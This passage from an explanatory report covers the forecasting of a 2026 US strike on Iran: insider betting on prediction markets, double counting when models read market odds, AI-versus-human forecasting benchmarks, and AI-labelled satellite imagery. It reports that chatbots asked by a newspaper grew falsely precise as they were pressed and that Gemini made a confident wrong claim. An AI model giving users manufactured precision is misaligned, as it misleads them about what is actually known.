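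The currency error exaggerated the profit a hundredfold but did not affect the evidence about timing. A more damaging objection to the paper's main claim came from a finance newsletter, which reported that short sales on the same day made up more than 90 percent of trading in similar funds for Canada, Brazil, Norway, the United Kingdom, Denmark and Egypt. Such figures can result from ordinary trading, because a dealer records a short sale when it fills a customer's purchase with shares it does not yet own. If the signal often appears where no attack is coming, its likelihood ratio can't be far above 1.

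Israel's securities regulator found nothing abnormal, but said its findings covered only trading inside Israel (BNN Bloomberg, 2023). Mitts told Axios that the regulator had not examined the New York fund or the short-dated options that the paper also discussed. The inquiry therefore doesn't rule out informed trading abroad, though the comparison with other countries' funds removes much of the reason to suspect it. Jackson and Mitts also started with a known attack and looked for odd trades before it, and such a search will usually find some in a market with thousands of securities.

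### Telling insiders from lucky gamblers

People can make the same mistake with prediction markets. If bettors with no inside knowledge place 1,000 large bets at 7 cents on unrelated events, and the prices are fair, about 70 of the bets will win and pay about 14 times the stake. Reporters who look through the winners afterwards will find new accounts whose timing seems remarkable, even though those bettors were just lucky.

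A filter applied before the outcome would avoid this hindsight but would still raise many false alarms. In an invented example, 10,000 accounts trade on military events, and ten of them belong to insiders. A filter for new accounts with large one-sided bets catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It flags about 108 accounts in total, and about 93 percent of those do not belong to insiders. In real markets, insiders are probably also rare enough that even an accurate filter would flag mostly innocent people.

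In April 2026 the Associated Press reported that a group of new Polymarket accounts had made hundreds of thousands of dollars on highly specific bets on whether the United States and Iran would reach a ceasefire on 7 April. The White House warned its staff the same day against trading on private information, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Several new accounts making the same precise bet are more suspicious than one, but they may amount to only one piece of evidence, because accounts can copy each other or belong to a single person.

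Polymarket and the police can learn much more than the public. An exchange can see the email address behind an account and sometimes where its money came from. Polymarket says it flagged Van Dyke's trading to the authorities, according to Inquisitr. ABC News reports that the company has moved to increase its monitoring since his arrest.

If soldiers and officials stop betting because they fear prison, a larger share of unusual bets will come from gamblers and amateur analysts, so an unusual bet will be weaker evidence of an operation. Insiders who keep betting will have more reason to use several accounts or bet small amounts. American law allows the CFTC to keep war contracts off the exchanges it regulates. A ban does not stop trading on offshore platforms, but it may leave fewer people trading there, which would make it easier for a few traders to push a price away from a sensible estimate.

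### When models read the odds

A language model with web search can find a market's odds as easily as a news story, and traders can ask the model for advice. If the model treats the odds as evidence and traders then bet on its answer, the same rumour can be counted several times.

A model that reads both market odds and the news can count the same evidence twice. Suppose traders put the chance of a strike at 10 percent, and then a rumour appears that is twice as likely if a strike is coming as if it isn't. The correct estimate is now 18 percent, and the market price moves to match. A model searching the news finds both the new odds and the rumour. If it starts from 18 percent and doubles the odds because of the rumour, its estimate is 31 percent. Some of its users then buy shares until the price reaches 31 cents. Another trader's model reads that price alongside the same rumour and estimates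 47 percent, although no new information about a strike has appeared. News outlets may report the jump in price as a sign that someone knows something, and the next model will find those reports too.

Ordinary traders can break the loop. Someone who has examined the rumour and still thinks the probability is 18 percent can sell at 47 cents and expect to gain 29 cents a share. But in a market on secret operations, that trader has to consider that a buyer may be an insider. The Van Dyke case makes this fear more reasonable. If fear keeps enough sceptics out, the price can stay high even without new information.

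The loop can also make people too calm. In June 2025, when American bombers were reported to be heading for Guam, a trader who believed the reports would have had a reason to sell any contract that paid out if a strike happened that night. If such sales lowered the price, a model that read both the reports and the price could have mistaken the price for independent confirmation of the reports, although both came from the same decoy.

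To avoid counting a rumour twice, a model should treat the price as already reflecting the public news and adjust it only for evidence that is newer or that traders seem to have missed. This is difficult because the model rarely has information about which reports the traders had seen. Researchers can check for double counting by asking for an estimate before and after giving the model the odds. They also have to remove the odds from any news articles used for the first estimate, because reporters now routinely quote them.

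## How well do language models forecast military strikes?

By late 2026 the best AI systems were about as accurate as professional forecasters on questions about world events in general, but nobody had shown that they could reliably predict the day of a military strike. xAI's chatbot Grok made the best-known correct prediction. In a newspaper's test of four chatbots, published on 25 February 2026, it named 28 February as the day the United States would attack Iran, and the attack began that day. But the four chatbots' answers covered so many days that one of them could easily have been right by luck.

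### AI systems against professional forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the AI systems can't copy them. In the tournament that began in January 2026, ten professionals competed against the ten best of 173 AI systems on 99 questions. Metaculus combined each team's forecasts and scored the AI team relative to the professionals, with zero meaning equal accuracy. The AI team was 1.25 points per question behind, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. The AI team in the tournament for the second quarter of 2025 was 20 points behind.

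The gap was smaller still in the summer, when the professionals led by 0.26 points (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 93.5 percent of the time. The AI systems were weaker individually, and four of the ten professionals beat every one of them.

Most of these questions have little to do with secret operations. Metaculus's examples from the spring are how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date. The AI team did slightly worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions, the form that questions about strikes usually take, and slightly better on numerical ones, although the samples were small.

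In the Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems compete individually on about fifty questions, such as who will win Nepal's elections and whether the United States will attack Iran. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people took the first two places in spring 2026 and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. An AI system was leading the summer Cup on 20 August, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). AI systems finished first and second in September, and AFP reported in October that none had won before. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but now considers them close.

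ForecastBench is a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have forecast unusually well over many questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for how hard the different questions were.

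### The price in the prompt

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and most entrants can see the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with that price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. The two that came closest to beating it were Cassi AI's system, which led ForecastBench in July, and the superforecasters.

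Dominus's statistical comparison used the market's price on the day the forecasts were due, which made the test a little harder because that price was more accurate than the older one in the prompt. About a quarter of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard scored above the estimated level for copying the older price, though some may have done so by chance.

Seeing the market price helps weaker systems a great deal. ForecastBench runs its own basic models, which have no access to news, on the same questions with and without the price. They scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, on an index where always answering 50 percent scores 50. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. When a model that has seen the price forecasts a strike well, most of that accuracy may therefore come from the traders.

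But a model can be less accurate than a market and still improve on it. Suppose a market puts the chance of a strike at 10 percent and a model, working without the price, says 30 percent. A combined forecast can move part of the way towards the model:

combined forecast = market + *λ* × (model − market)

If *λ* is 0.1, the result is 12 percent. The best value of *λ* depends on the market's past errors. If the market has tended to be too low when the model's forecast was higher, and too high when it was lower, *λ* should be above zero, even if the model's forecasts are usually too extreme.

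Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested four open models without search tools on 4,974 forecasting questions. The best model's Brier score was 25 percent worse than that of the markets, crowds and statistical models it was compared with. Combining the models' forecasts with those from these sources still improved on the sources alone by 3.35 percent. The benefit was about half as large when the models saw the other forecast first, and it was larger where few people were trading or forecasting. The researchers did not report results for strikes separately, but a market on a narrowly defined military event may attract few traders.

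The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect these gains to level off. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, they predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because most of the remaining error is unavoidable. The results so far are consistent with that prediction. Forecasts of a strike's date, for example, clearly have some unavoidable error when nobody has chosen the date yet.

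### What models assume about different countries

Overall accuracy can hide large differences between regions. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) compared English-language news coverage with recorded conflict events in 22 countries from 2020 to 2026. Myanmar received 0.29 articles per event, while Israel received 63.9, more than 200 times as many.

Nemkova then asked two older models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o, whether deaths from fighting in a country would rise more than 30 percent above their recent level over a 30-day period. The models received only the country's name and the dates. For the seven countries with the least coverage, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases and was right in 53. For the four with the most coverage, which included Iran and Israel, GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases and was wrong in five. In these groups, the models' predictions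 reflected the country and did not change with the dates.

A simple statistical formula did better overall than either language model. Nemkova measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a forecaster's alarms that were right with the share of escalations it caught. The formula scored 0.40, Llama 0.37 and GPT-4o 0.33. Always predicting escalation also scored 0.33. The formula had an advantage because it used recent death counts that the models did not have. But when Nemkova gave the models three months of event counts, their scores fell to 0.25 and 0.17. Those counts were a poor guide to escalation because they recorded events and not deaths, and the models seem to have relied on them too heavily.

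These models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and they were given no news. Their answers still show what a model may fall back on when news is scarce. A model that predicts stability in Iran by default will need strong evidence to forecast a strike there, and one that always predicts deterioration in Somalia will warn too often for its warnings to be useful.

Uneven knowledge can also distort the historical record that a forecaster uses for base rates. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, had small open models sort reports of violence and protest into six types. Four general-purpose models classified 65 to 79 percent of events in Nigeria correctly, but only 62 to 70 percent in Cameroon. Two models that the researchers had trained on African conflict data got at least 94 percent right in both countries, so training on good data can fix the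 weakness.

### Four chatbots and one date

By late February 2026 the United States was negotiating with Iran, but it had also assembled a large force in the Middle East and withdrawn non-essential embassy staff and their families from Beirut. On 19 February President Trump gave Iran about 10 to 15 days to make a deal, which meant a deadline between 1 and 6 March. Negotiators were due to meet in Geneva on 26 February. But a senior American official told Reuters that the forces would not all be in place until mid-March.

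The Jerusalem Post (2026) asked four chatbots to consider all factors and "tell me exactly what day the US will attack Iran". The newspaper then pressed them to be more specific, and published the answers on 25 February as a test of how chatbots behave under pressure.

Claude, made by Anthropic, at first refused to give a date. It replied that nobody could know the day, that any date would be made up, and that even the decision-makers did not know yet. It still refused when the newspaper pressed it again. Later it produced a set of scenarios. The most likely, at 40 to 45 percent, was a limited strike followed by a pause and more diplomatic pressure. Claude gave early to mid-March as the period of highest risk and, after another prompt, narrowed this to the weekend of 7 and 8 March.

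Google's Gemini first gave a sequence of events to watch, including Iran's written response, the diplomacy and the end of Trump's deadline. In a later run, using a research mode that searches at length, it predicted that the attack would start between the evening of 4 March and the evening of 6 March, "almost certainly" at night.

From the start, Grok predicted a strike on 28 February if the Geneva talks failed. The newspaper tried again with a test version of Grok that reportedly ran four agents at once. This version said it couldn't predict the day with certainty, then gave the same date. It listed developments that could change the date, such as a breakthrough, a stopgap deal, an attack by one of Iran's allies, or political resistance in Washington.

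The first forecast from OpenAI's ChatGPT was 1 March, with danger lasting until 6 March. After a much longer research run, the forecast changed to 3 March, American time. It cited Trump's deadline, Secretary of State Marco Rubio's planned 28 February visit to Israel, and the possibility that some forces would not be ready until mid-March.

The Jerusalem Post observed that the models' answers became more specific as it pressed them harder, although the situation itself had not become clearer. A user who sees only the last answer would not know that its precision came from the prompting.

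The attack began early on 28 February, and the claim that Grok had predicted it spread online within minutes. In a follow-up article, The Jerusalem Post attributed the spread partly to Grok's close connection with X, the social network Musk also owns, where many people share breaking news and screenshots.

### How surprising was the match?

Between them, the chatbots named 8 of the 12 days from 25 February to 8 March (28 February, 1 March and every day from 3 to 8 March). If an attack was certain in that period and equally likely on each day, the chance that at least one chatbot would name the right day by luck was 67 percent. If the chance of any attack in the period was only 40 percent, the chance of a lucky match falls to 27 percent.

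Grok's correct answer is weak evidence of skill. Its own chance of picking the right one of the 12 days by luck was one in twelve, but nobody is known to have singled out Grok beforehand, and any of the four chatbots could have been credited with predicting the war. Even if one of them could always identify the right day, a match by at least one would be only 1.5 times as likely as under pure luck. Grok's second run adds little evidence because it came from a version of the same chatbot during the same week's news.

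A score that also counts misses is more informative. It is the sum, over the 12 days, of the squared difference between the probability a forecaster assigned to that day and the outcome, which is 1 for the day of the attack and 0 for the others. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. The scores in the table are based on each chatbot's last answer, taken literally. When that answer covers several days, the probability is divided equally among them.

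| Forecast | Last answer | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 28 February | 0 |
| Equal chance on all 12 days | None | 0.92 |
| Gemini | 4 to 6 March | 1.33 |
| Claude | 7 or 8 March | 1.50 |
| ChatGPT | 3 March | 2.00 |

The four chatbots average 1.21, which is worse than the score for spreading the probability evenly across the days. Treating their answers as certain is harsh, since none of them claimed certainty, but the newspaper asked for a date, and a date alone can't be scored any other way. On this measure, a forecaster who always puts all the probability on one day has to be right more than 54 percent of the time to beat an even spread over 12 days.

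Trump's deadline was the most obvious clue among the chatbots' reasons, and both of ChatGPT's dates and Gemini's whole window fell inside it. But the attack came nine days after he announced the deadline, before even the shorter version had run out. The official's remark about mid-March suggested an even later date. Gemini also confidently but wrongly claimed that the attack would come at night. The operation began at 1:15 a.m. in Washington, which is 9:45 a.m. in Tehran.

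According to the follow-up article, an Israeli defence official told Reuters after the attack that planners had set the launch date weeks in advance. Trump could still have changed the date until he gave the order on 27 February. The newspaper reports no evidence that Grok found any trace of the plan. The reasons it cites for Grok's answer are publicly reported talks, threats and deadlines.

### Forecasts from the news alone

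Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, studied the same crisis more systematically. They chose 11 moments from 27 February to 6 March and wrote 42 questions whose answers they could check later. For each moment, they gave five models news articles published since 1 February and asked for an analysis and a probability. There were 158 articles for the first moment and 1,787 by the last, although a length limit cut off the oldest. All five models had finished training before the war. The researchers asked each question once, and two of them read every answer to extract the probability.

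Only the questions for 27 February test whether the models could predict the attack. One asked whether the United States was likely to strike Iranian territory. Another asked whether it could prioritize sanctions or diplomatic pressure over military action. The paper scores how close each answer was to the outcome. The models' probabilities can be calculated from these scores if the researchers counted the correct answer as yes for the question about strikes and no for the one about sanctions and diplomacy.

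| Model | US strikes on Iran | Sanctions or diplomacy ahead of force |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75% | 65% |

All five models treated the build-up as more than a show of force. Claude wrote that sending so many ships and aircraft had itself created pressure to use them, and called the build-up "a trap of Trump's own making". Gemini wrote that observers in the region saw real preparation for war.

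The models disagreed about how much the Geneva talks mattered. Omani mediators had reported "significant progress", which GPT-5.4 cited as strong evidence that Washington had not given up on diplomacy. Gemini rated a narrow deal, with the force kept in place as a threat, as the most likely outcome. Claude gave the talks much less weight. Its forecast was closer to what happened, but one crisis is not enough to show whether discounting talks generally improves forecasts, because the same reasoning would have looked wrong in a crisis that ended in a deal.

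The wording of a question also affected the answers. When Li and colleagues asked how the conflict was most likely to be resolved, every model's answer for 27 February predicted a fairly quick and clean settlement and treated the build-up mainly as a bargaining tool. GPT-5.4, which had put the chance of strikes at 75 percent, described a limited nuclear agreement through Oman. Asking how a conflict will be resolved encourages a model to describe a resolution, so someone who asked only that question would have been reassured.

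For every model, the two probabilities in the table add up to more than 100 percent. They can still be consistent because neither question had a deadline, so the United States could have tried diplomacy for a month and then attacked. Without a deadline, the high figures also provide almost no tactical warning. The average chance of strikes was 81 percent, or about 4 percent a day if spread evenly over the 19 days from 28 February to the paper's date of 18 March.

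The models also may not have added anything to what the press had already reported. Qwen's answer to a later question mentions an 18 February article in which a source put the chance of "kinetic action", meaning an attack, at 90 percent. None of the five models gave a higher probability on 27 February, and the study did not include forecasts by people who had read the same articles.

Across all 42 questions, the models averaged 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect and always answering 50 percent scores 0.5. They did best on economic consequences such as gas prices, at 0.79, and worse on political signals and on whether the war would draw in other countries, both at 0.67. Most of these questions are about what would follow an attack that had already begun.

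The scale rewards overconfidence. Li and colleagues scored forecasts as 1 minus the average unsquared gap between probability and outcome. If a forecaster believes an event is 70 percent likely, answering 70 percent earns an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58. Answering 100 percent earns 0.70, because the forecaster expects to score 1 seven times in ten and 0 otherwise. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the 70 percent answer gets 0.21 and the 100 percent answer gets 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if an honest forecast gets the best expected score, as it does under the Brier score. The researchers acknowledged that assertive models could look better than they were, and treated the numbers as secondary to their reading of the answers.

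### Information from the future

Temporal leakage, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the model, can distort a test on past events. If a model learned about an attack during training, telling it to ignore the outcome does not work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus's review of its own analyses and outside research, cites a study that found a 52 percent gap in Brier scores between models told to ignore the outcome and models that had never learned it. Search can also leak later information, because a search engine may give an article the wrong date. According to the review, several claims of superhuman forecasting rested on tests with such flaws. It favors testing models on events that have not happened yet.

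Li and colleagues avoided the training problem by using a war that began after the models' training ended, and they accepted only articles published before each moment. These are good safeguards, but the paper contains two signs that later information got through.

The researchers wrote at least some of the questions with hindsight. One question for 27 February is whether "the announcement of Operation Epic Fury" signals a broader conflict. That was the American name for the attack, which began the next day, so someone writing on the 27th could not have known about the announcement. The models answered each question separately, so the name would not have reached them when they estimated the chance of strikes. The researchers also chose the 11 moments partly by asking five people in the region which events they remembered most vividly, so days on which nothing happened had little chance of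 being included.

The other, more serious sign appears in an answer by Claude that the paper prints in full. The question, set on 28 February just after the American and Israeli attack, was whether Iran would retaliate. Claude's answer refers to Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's new supreme leader, although the paper's own timeline puts his succession on 3 March. It also lists Iranian missile strikes on American bases in five countries as past events. Claude apparently read that Iran had retaliated before it gave retaliation a 95 percent chance.

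Since the model's training had ended earlier, the news package is the most likely source. Outlets often update an article under its original date. If the researchers downloaded such an article days later, it would have passed their filter because of its old date, and the model would have read the new text. The paper does not settle whether this happened. The passages it quotes from the answers for 27 February do not mention the attack as a fact, but the news package for that date was produced with the same filter, so the figures of 75 to 90 percent need some caution.

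Tiwari and colleagues took a different precaution and used only models whose training had ended at least 31 days before the forecast date. They warned that the models might still have learned something about the outcomes.

### What a sound test of timing needs

A test has to include many crises, because a few lucky dates can look like skill. If a forecaster names one day out of twelve in each of 20 crises that end in a strike, luck alone would produce five or more correct answers only about 2 percent of the time, so five would be good evidence of skill. But a forecaster who could name the right day one time in four would reach five only 59 percent of the time. Twenty crises are therefore barely enough to detect a very valuable ability, and large American attacks do not happen that often. Researchers would probably have to include smaller strikes and other countries, then check that the result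 does not come from a few heavily covered places.

The list also has to contain crises that ended without a strike. The researchers should choose all the crises by a rule that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as including every case in which a government publicly threatens force and moves major units.

Each forecaster should give a probability for every day, including the probability that no strike will come. In a 30-day crisis with a strike on the last day, a forecaster who says 3 percent every morning has an average Brier score of 0.032, and one who always says zero scores 0.033, so the score hardly separates a reasonable baseline from ruling out a strike every day. A forecaster who says 1 percent for 29 days and 30 percent on the last scores 0.016, half the error, despite never thinking a strike more likely than not. Researchers could also use a logarithmic score, which is based on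 the logarithm of the probability given to what happened and infinitely penalizes anyone who said zero on the day of the strike.

The questions need precise definitions. "The US will attack Iran" leaves open whether a cyberattack or an Israeli strike with American help would count. The questions also need to specify a time zone. ChatGPT's answer of 3 March, for example, included a caveat that the date could be 4 March in Israel.

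Researchers should record the forecasts before the outcome, along with the exact text each model read, because an article can be edited later without a change to its date. They should count every run of every model, so that nobody can later pick out the one that matched. Publishing daily strike probabilities during a crisis could alert a target or move a market, but the researchers could give the forecasts to a third party and release them afterwards.

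Finally, a test needs to compare the models with markets and experienced human forecasters. A market price from the same hour shows what traders already believed, and forecasts from people who have read the same articles show how well careful reading alone can do. Metaculus already hides professionals' forecasts from AI systems and scores both on the same questions, so much of the method exists. The Jerusalem Post's exercise has a record of its answers made in advance, which most stories of successful predictions lack, but it covered one crisis and included no human forecasters for comparison. Li and colleagues collected probabilities from several models, but only one of their 11 moments came before the attack.

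## What happened when AI-labelled images of US forces were published in 2026?

In the weeks before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, a small Chinese company called MizarVision published satellite images of American ships, aircraft and bases, labelled with the help of AI. The images let anyone follow the build-up but did not show when the attack would come. Iran later struck several of the bases in the images, though it is still unclear whether it used the company's posts to do so. The American government sanctioned the company, and the main American image sellers restricted public access to their images of the region.

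### The company and its posts

MizarVision says it was founded in March 2021, according to Pekingnology, a newsletter about China. NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell* reports that it has fewer than 200 employees. NDTV and the aviation magazine FlightGlobal place it in Shanghai, while The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026) places it in Hangzhou. Hangzhou is more likely, because the US State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on sanctions lists the company as Meentropy Technology (Hangzhou) Co. Ltd. MizarVision is private but holds a certificate that China requires of its military suppliers.

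A Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima reports that MizarVision had published analyses of the movements of two American aircraft carriers, the Gerald R. Ford and the Abraham Lincoln, since at least 2025. On 30 January 2026 the Chinese newspaper Global Times published the company's images of American aircraft and ships gathering in the Middle East, according to Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026). NDTV dates the first major batch of images to 20 February, and FlightGlobal dates the company's first post on X to 24 February.

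On 26 February MizarVision posted images of the Ford with aircraft on its deck, the Lincoln apparently meeting a supply ship off Oman, and fighters, tankers and transport aircraft on the Indian Ocean island of Diego Garcia. The next day it posted an image of eleven F-22 fighters at Ovda air base in Israel. The attack on Iran began about 24 hours later. Other images of Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia had labels on tankers and seven E-3 radar planes, which direct air operations. MizarVision kept posting after the war began, including a 28 February image of air defence batteries around al-Udeid air base in Qatar.

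### Whose satellites took the pictures?

MizarVision has no satellites of its own, according to FlightGlobal, and does not say where it gets each image. Hu Bo, who directs a Chinese research group that monitors military activity in the South China Sea, told Pekingnology he was "100% sure" that the images of the build-up came from American and European satellites. Analysts can estimate a satellite's position from the contents of an image and the time it was taken, then compare that position with published orbits. Hu also thought the images' level of detail matched that of Western satellites.

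A MizarVision representative told the South China Morning Post that the company used both Western and Chinese commercial suppliers. Ryan Fedasiuk, a security researcher, told The Washington Post he understood that MizarVision bought many images from the operator of Jilin-1, China's largest group of commercial imaging satellites. The Post also reported that some of the published images appeared to come from Vantor, an American company formerly called Maxar, and from Europe's Airbus. Vantor says it sells nothing to Chinese entities. Planet Labs, another American company, says it checked and found that the wartime images were not from its satellites.

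In April, Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that Airbus was the most plausible source of the images. The committee and an outside expert had simulated the paths of four Airbus satellites over 48 hours to see whether any of them could have taken one of the pictures of Prince Sultan Air Base. They checked when each satellite was in position, could point its camera at the base and had enough daylight. They found a window of roughly ten hours each day when at least one satellite met all three conditions.

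The simulation shows that Airbus could have taken the picture, not that it did. The windows covered most of the daylight hours, so almost any daytime photograph would have fallen within one. Moolenaar ruled out Chinese satellites partly because he thought they could not show details smaller than a metre, but within days the Financial Times reported that Iran was using a Chinese-built satellite that could. Moolenaar doesn't discuss Vantor in his letter. Defense One's *US must adjust to Iran’s use of commercial satellite photos* (2026) reports that Airbus denied the allegations and said the letter contained many inaccuracies.

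A mixture of Western and Chinese images fits the evidence best. The sellers' denials could still be true, because a customer or reseller could have passed images on without their knowledge. But nobody has publicly traced the Prince Sultan picture to a particular satellite.

### What the software added

Developers typically train image recognition software on many pictures in which people have marked the objects of interest. The software learns to find similar shapes in new pictures and give each one a label and a position. FlightGlobal points out that identifying objects this way used to require a large team of skilled analysts, whereas software can scan thousands of photographs quickly. A small company could therefore count the aircraft at several bases and compare the counts from day to day.

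The software also makes MizarVision less dependent on any single supplier. Duveiller (2026), in *Vers un renseignement spatial accessible à tous* ("Towards space intelligence accessible to all"), published by the French institute Ifri, describes the company combining satellite images with webcams, radar and ship transponder signals. If one supplier stops delivering, the company can continue with the others. Duveiller considers this combination, more than any single image, the strength of its product.

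The accuracy of the labels is hard to judge. The Wall Street Journal could not independently verify the company's claims. In a report published in March, MizarVision tried to infer the movements of American bombers from the positions of refuelling tankers and from past strikes. Wang notes in *How a Chinese company said it used AI* that the role of artificial intelligence in that analysis was unclear. The company also claims on its website that it tracked the American escalation before the January raid in Venezuela "months in advance". But that build-up had been public for months, and analysts told The Washington Post that the raid itself had caught Beijing off guard.

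Even a perfectly labelled image could not have shown that the attack on Iran would come on 28 February. The Global Times published its pictures 29 days before the attack. The image from Ovda came much closer to the date, but MizarVision apparently posted it before President Trump had given the order. The timing also depended partly on where Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would be, which pictures of American bases did not show. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* says the CIA had reportedly found his location in the days before the strikes.

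The software also differs from a chat-based language model. It turns an image into labels, positions and counts, but it doesn't read diplomatic news, estimate the chance of an attack or weigh different kinds of evidence. Its output can still help a language model, because a caption turns a picture into text that a search engine can find. A chat assistant with web search would have had trouble using an unlabelled photograph of a runway, but it could have found a post saying that eleven F-22s were in Israel. The MizarVision case is therefore evidence about the material available to language models, not about how well they can predict an attack from it.

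### Did the images help Iran?

The most serious claim was that Chinese satellite images of bases were helping Iran. Duveiller cites an early April report by the Australian Broadcasting Corporation that US intelligence believed this. The claim could cover much more than MizarVision's posts. Duveiller treats it as established that Iran's Revolutionary Guards used satellite images to plan strikes and assess the damage, but says only that MizarVision's images may have contributed.

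Other outlets were less certain. FlightGlobal wrote early in the war that it was unclear whether Iran had used the images. In April, The Wall Street Journal could not determine whether or how Iran was using Chinese images to guide its operations, and The Washington Post found that American officials and experts disagreed over whether the Chinese companies' tools posed a genuine threat.

Part of the case against MizarVision is the timing of its images. It published a picture of Prince Sultan Air Base on 27 February, and Iran attacked the base less than 48 hours later, fatally wounding an American soldier. Moolenaar emphasised a later attack on the base, on 27 March, which wounded at least twelve Americans, damaged at least five tankers and destroyed an E-3. MizarVision had labelled aircraft of both types there a month earlier.

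These matches are weak evidence. Iran had an obvious reason to attack a large base full of American aircraft, so it would probably have struck Prince Sultan whether or not anyone in Tehran had seen the posts. The destroyed E-3 is more informative because aircraft move, but a picture from February could not show where one would be parked on 27 March. MizarVision published newer images of the base in the meantime that could have been more useful.

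Iran also had a better source of images. According to *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (2026), a Financial Times investigation published in The Irish Times, the Revolutionary Guards agreed in September 2024 to pay about $36.6 million for control of TEE-01B, a satellite that a Chinese company had built and launched. TEE-01B can show details about half a metre across, compared with about five metres for Iran's previous best military satellite. Leaked Iranian documents show that TEE-01B photographed Prince Sultan on 13, 14 and 15 March, around the time of a strike that damaged five tankers there. Beijing called the report untrue, according to Prothom Alo's *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases, FT reports*.

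A former CIA analyst told the Financial Times that Iran could combine the satellite's images with reports from human agents near the bases and with Russian satellite images. The Washington Post had already reported that Russia was giving Iran targeting information. In September, SatNews' *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026) also reported Russian help. A government with these sources probably did not need the free labelled pictures, though they could have saved its analysts time or covered a base that its satellite had missed. An armed group without a satellite or a friendly government would have gained more from them.

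Iran would not have needed recent pictures to locate much of what it hit. The Washington Post found 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). About 95 percent of these were structures, and an image from months earlier could have shown where most of them stood. The true share may be lower, because damaged buildings are easier to find afterwards than damaged aircraft, which crews can move. Recent pictures could still have shown which buildings were in use.

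All of this concerns targeting after the war began. There is no public evidence that MizarVision's images gave Iran warning of the attack on 28 February. The American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei, which suggests that Iran's leaders lacked a warning precise enough to protect him.

### Letters, delays and sanctions

American companies began restricting images before the government sanctioned anyone. On 9 March Planet told customers it would delay images of Iran, nearby military bases, the Gulf states and existing conflict zones by 14 days. It said it wanted to stop adversaries from using the images to target allied personnel and civilians, and that it had made the decision independently. But three industry sources told Breaking Defense that American officials had quietly urged companies to limit public access.

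On 4 April Planet went further and said it would withhold images of the region indefinitely to comply with a government request, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. Planet wrote in an email quoted by The Jerusalem Post that the government had asked all providers to do this "voluntarily". The halt applied retroactively from 8 March, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Planet still allowed some releases case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

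Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Citing a policy it had held for years, Vantor limited who could order new images or buy existing ones of areas where American and allied forces were operating or where adversaries were attacking. Airbus continued to supply news organisations with images of the damage. In his letter of 13 April, Moolenaar asked Hegseth for assurance that Airbus had stopped supplying images that endangered American forces. He accepted that commercial images could serve the public interest, but argued that labelled pictures of aircraft at an active base, published almost immediately, amounted to targeting data.

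The State Department sanctioned MizarVision and three other organisations on 8 May. It said it sanctioned MizarVision because the company "published open-source images detailing U.S. military activity" during the war. It acted under an executive order against people who give Iran services or assistance related to conventional arms. The department accused The Earth Eye, the company linked to TEE-01B, of providing images to Iran, and Chang Guang, which operates Jilin-1, of collecting images to meet Iranian requests. It also listed MizarVision for giving Iran arms-related assistance, but the only conduct by MizarVision that it described was publishing the images.

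The government therefore treated publishing the images publicly as assistance to one country. It did not have to show that any image was classified, which would have been difficult because classification rules don't cover pictures that a foreign company gathers for itself. The stated reason also leaves out the posts from before 28 February, which were the ones that revealed the build-up. The Chinese government had already denied involvement in April, saying the images came from open sources and that this was common practice in the market.

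### Should governments restrict commercial images?

Limits are easiest to justify for recent images of things that move. An image of a parked aircraft is most useful to an attacker in the hours after a satellite takes it, but an investigator can often still use it weeks later. A short delay can therefore remove much of the image's military value while preserving much of its public value. Limits can help even if Iran has other sources, because American satellites may show more detail or pass over at a different time, and weaker groups may have nothing comparable.

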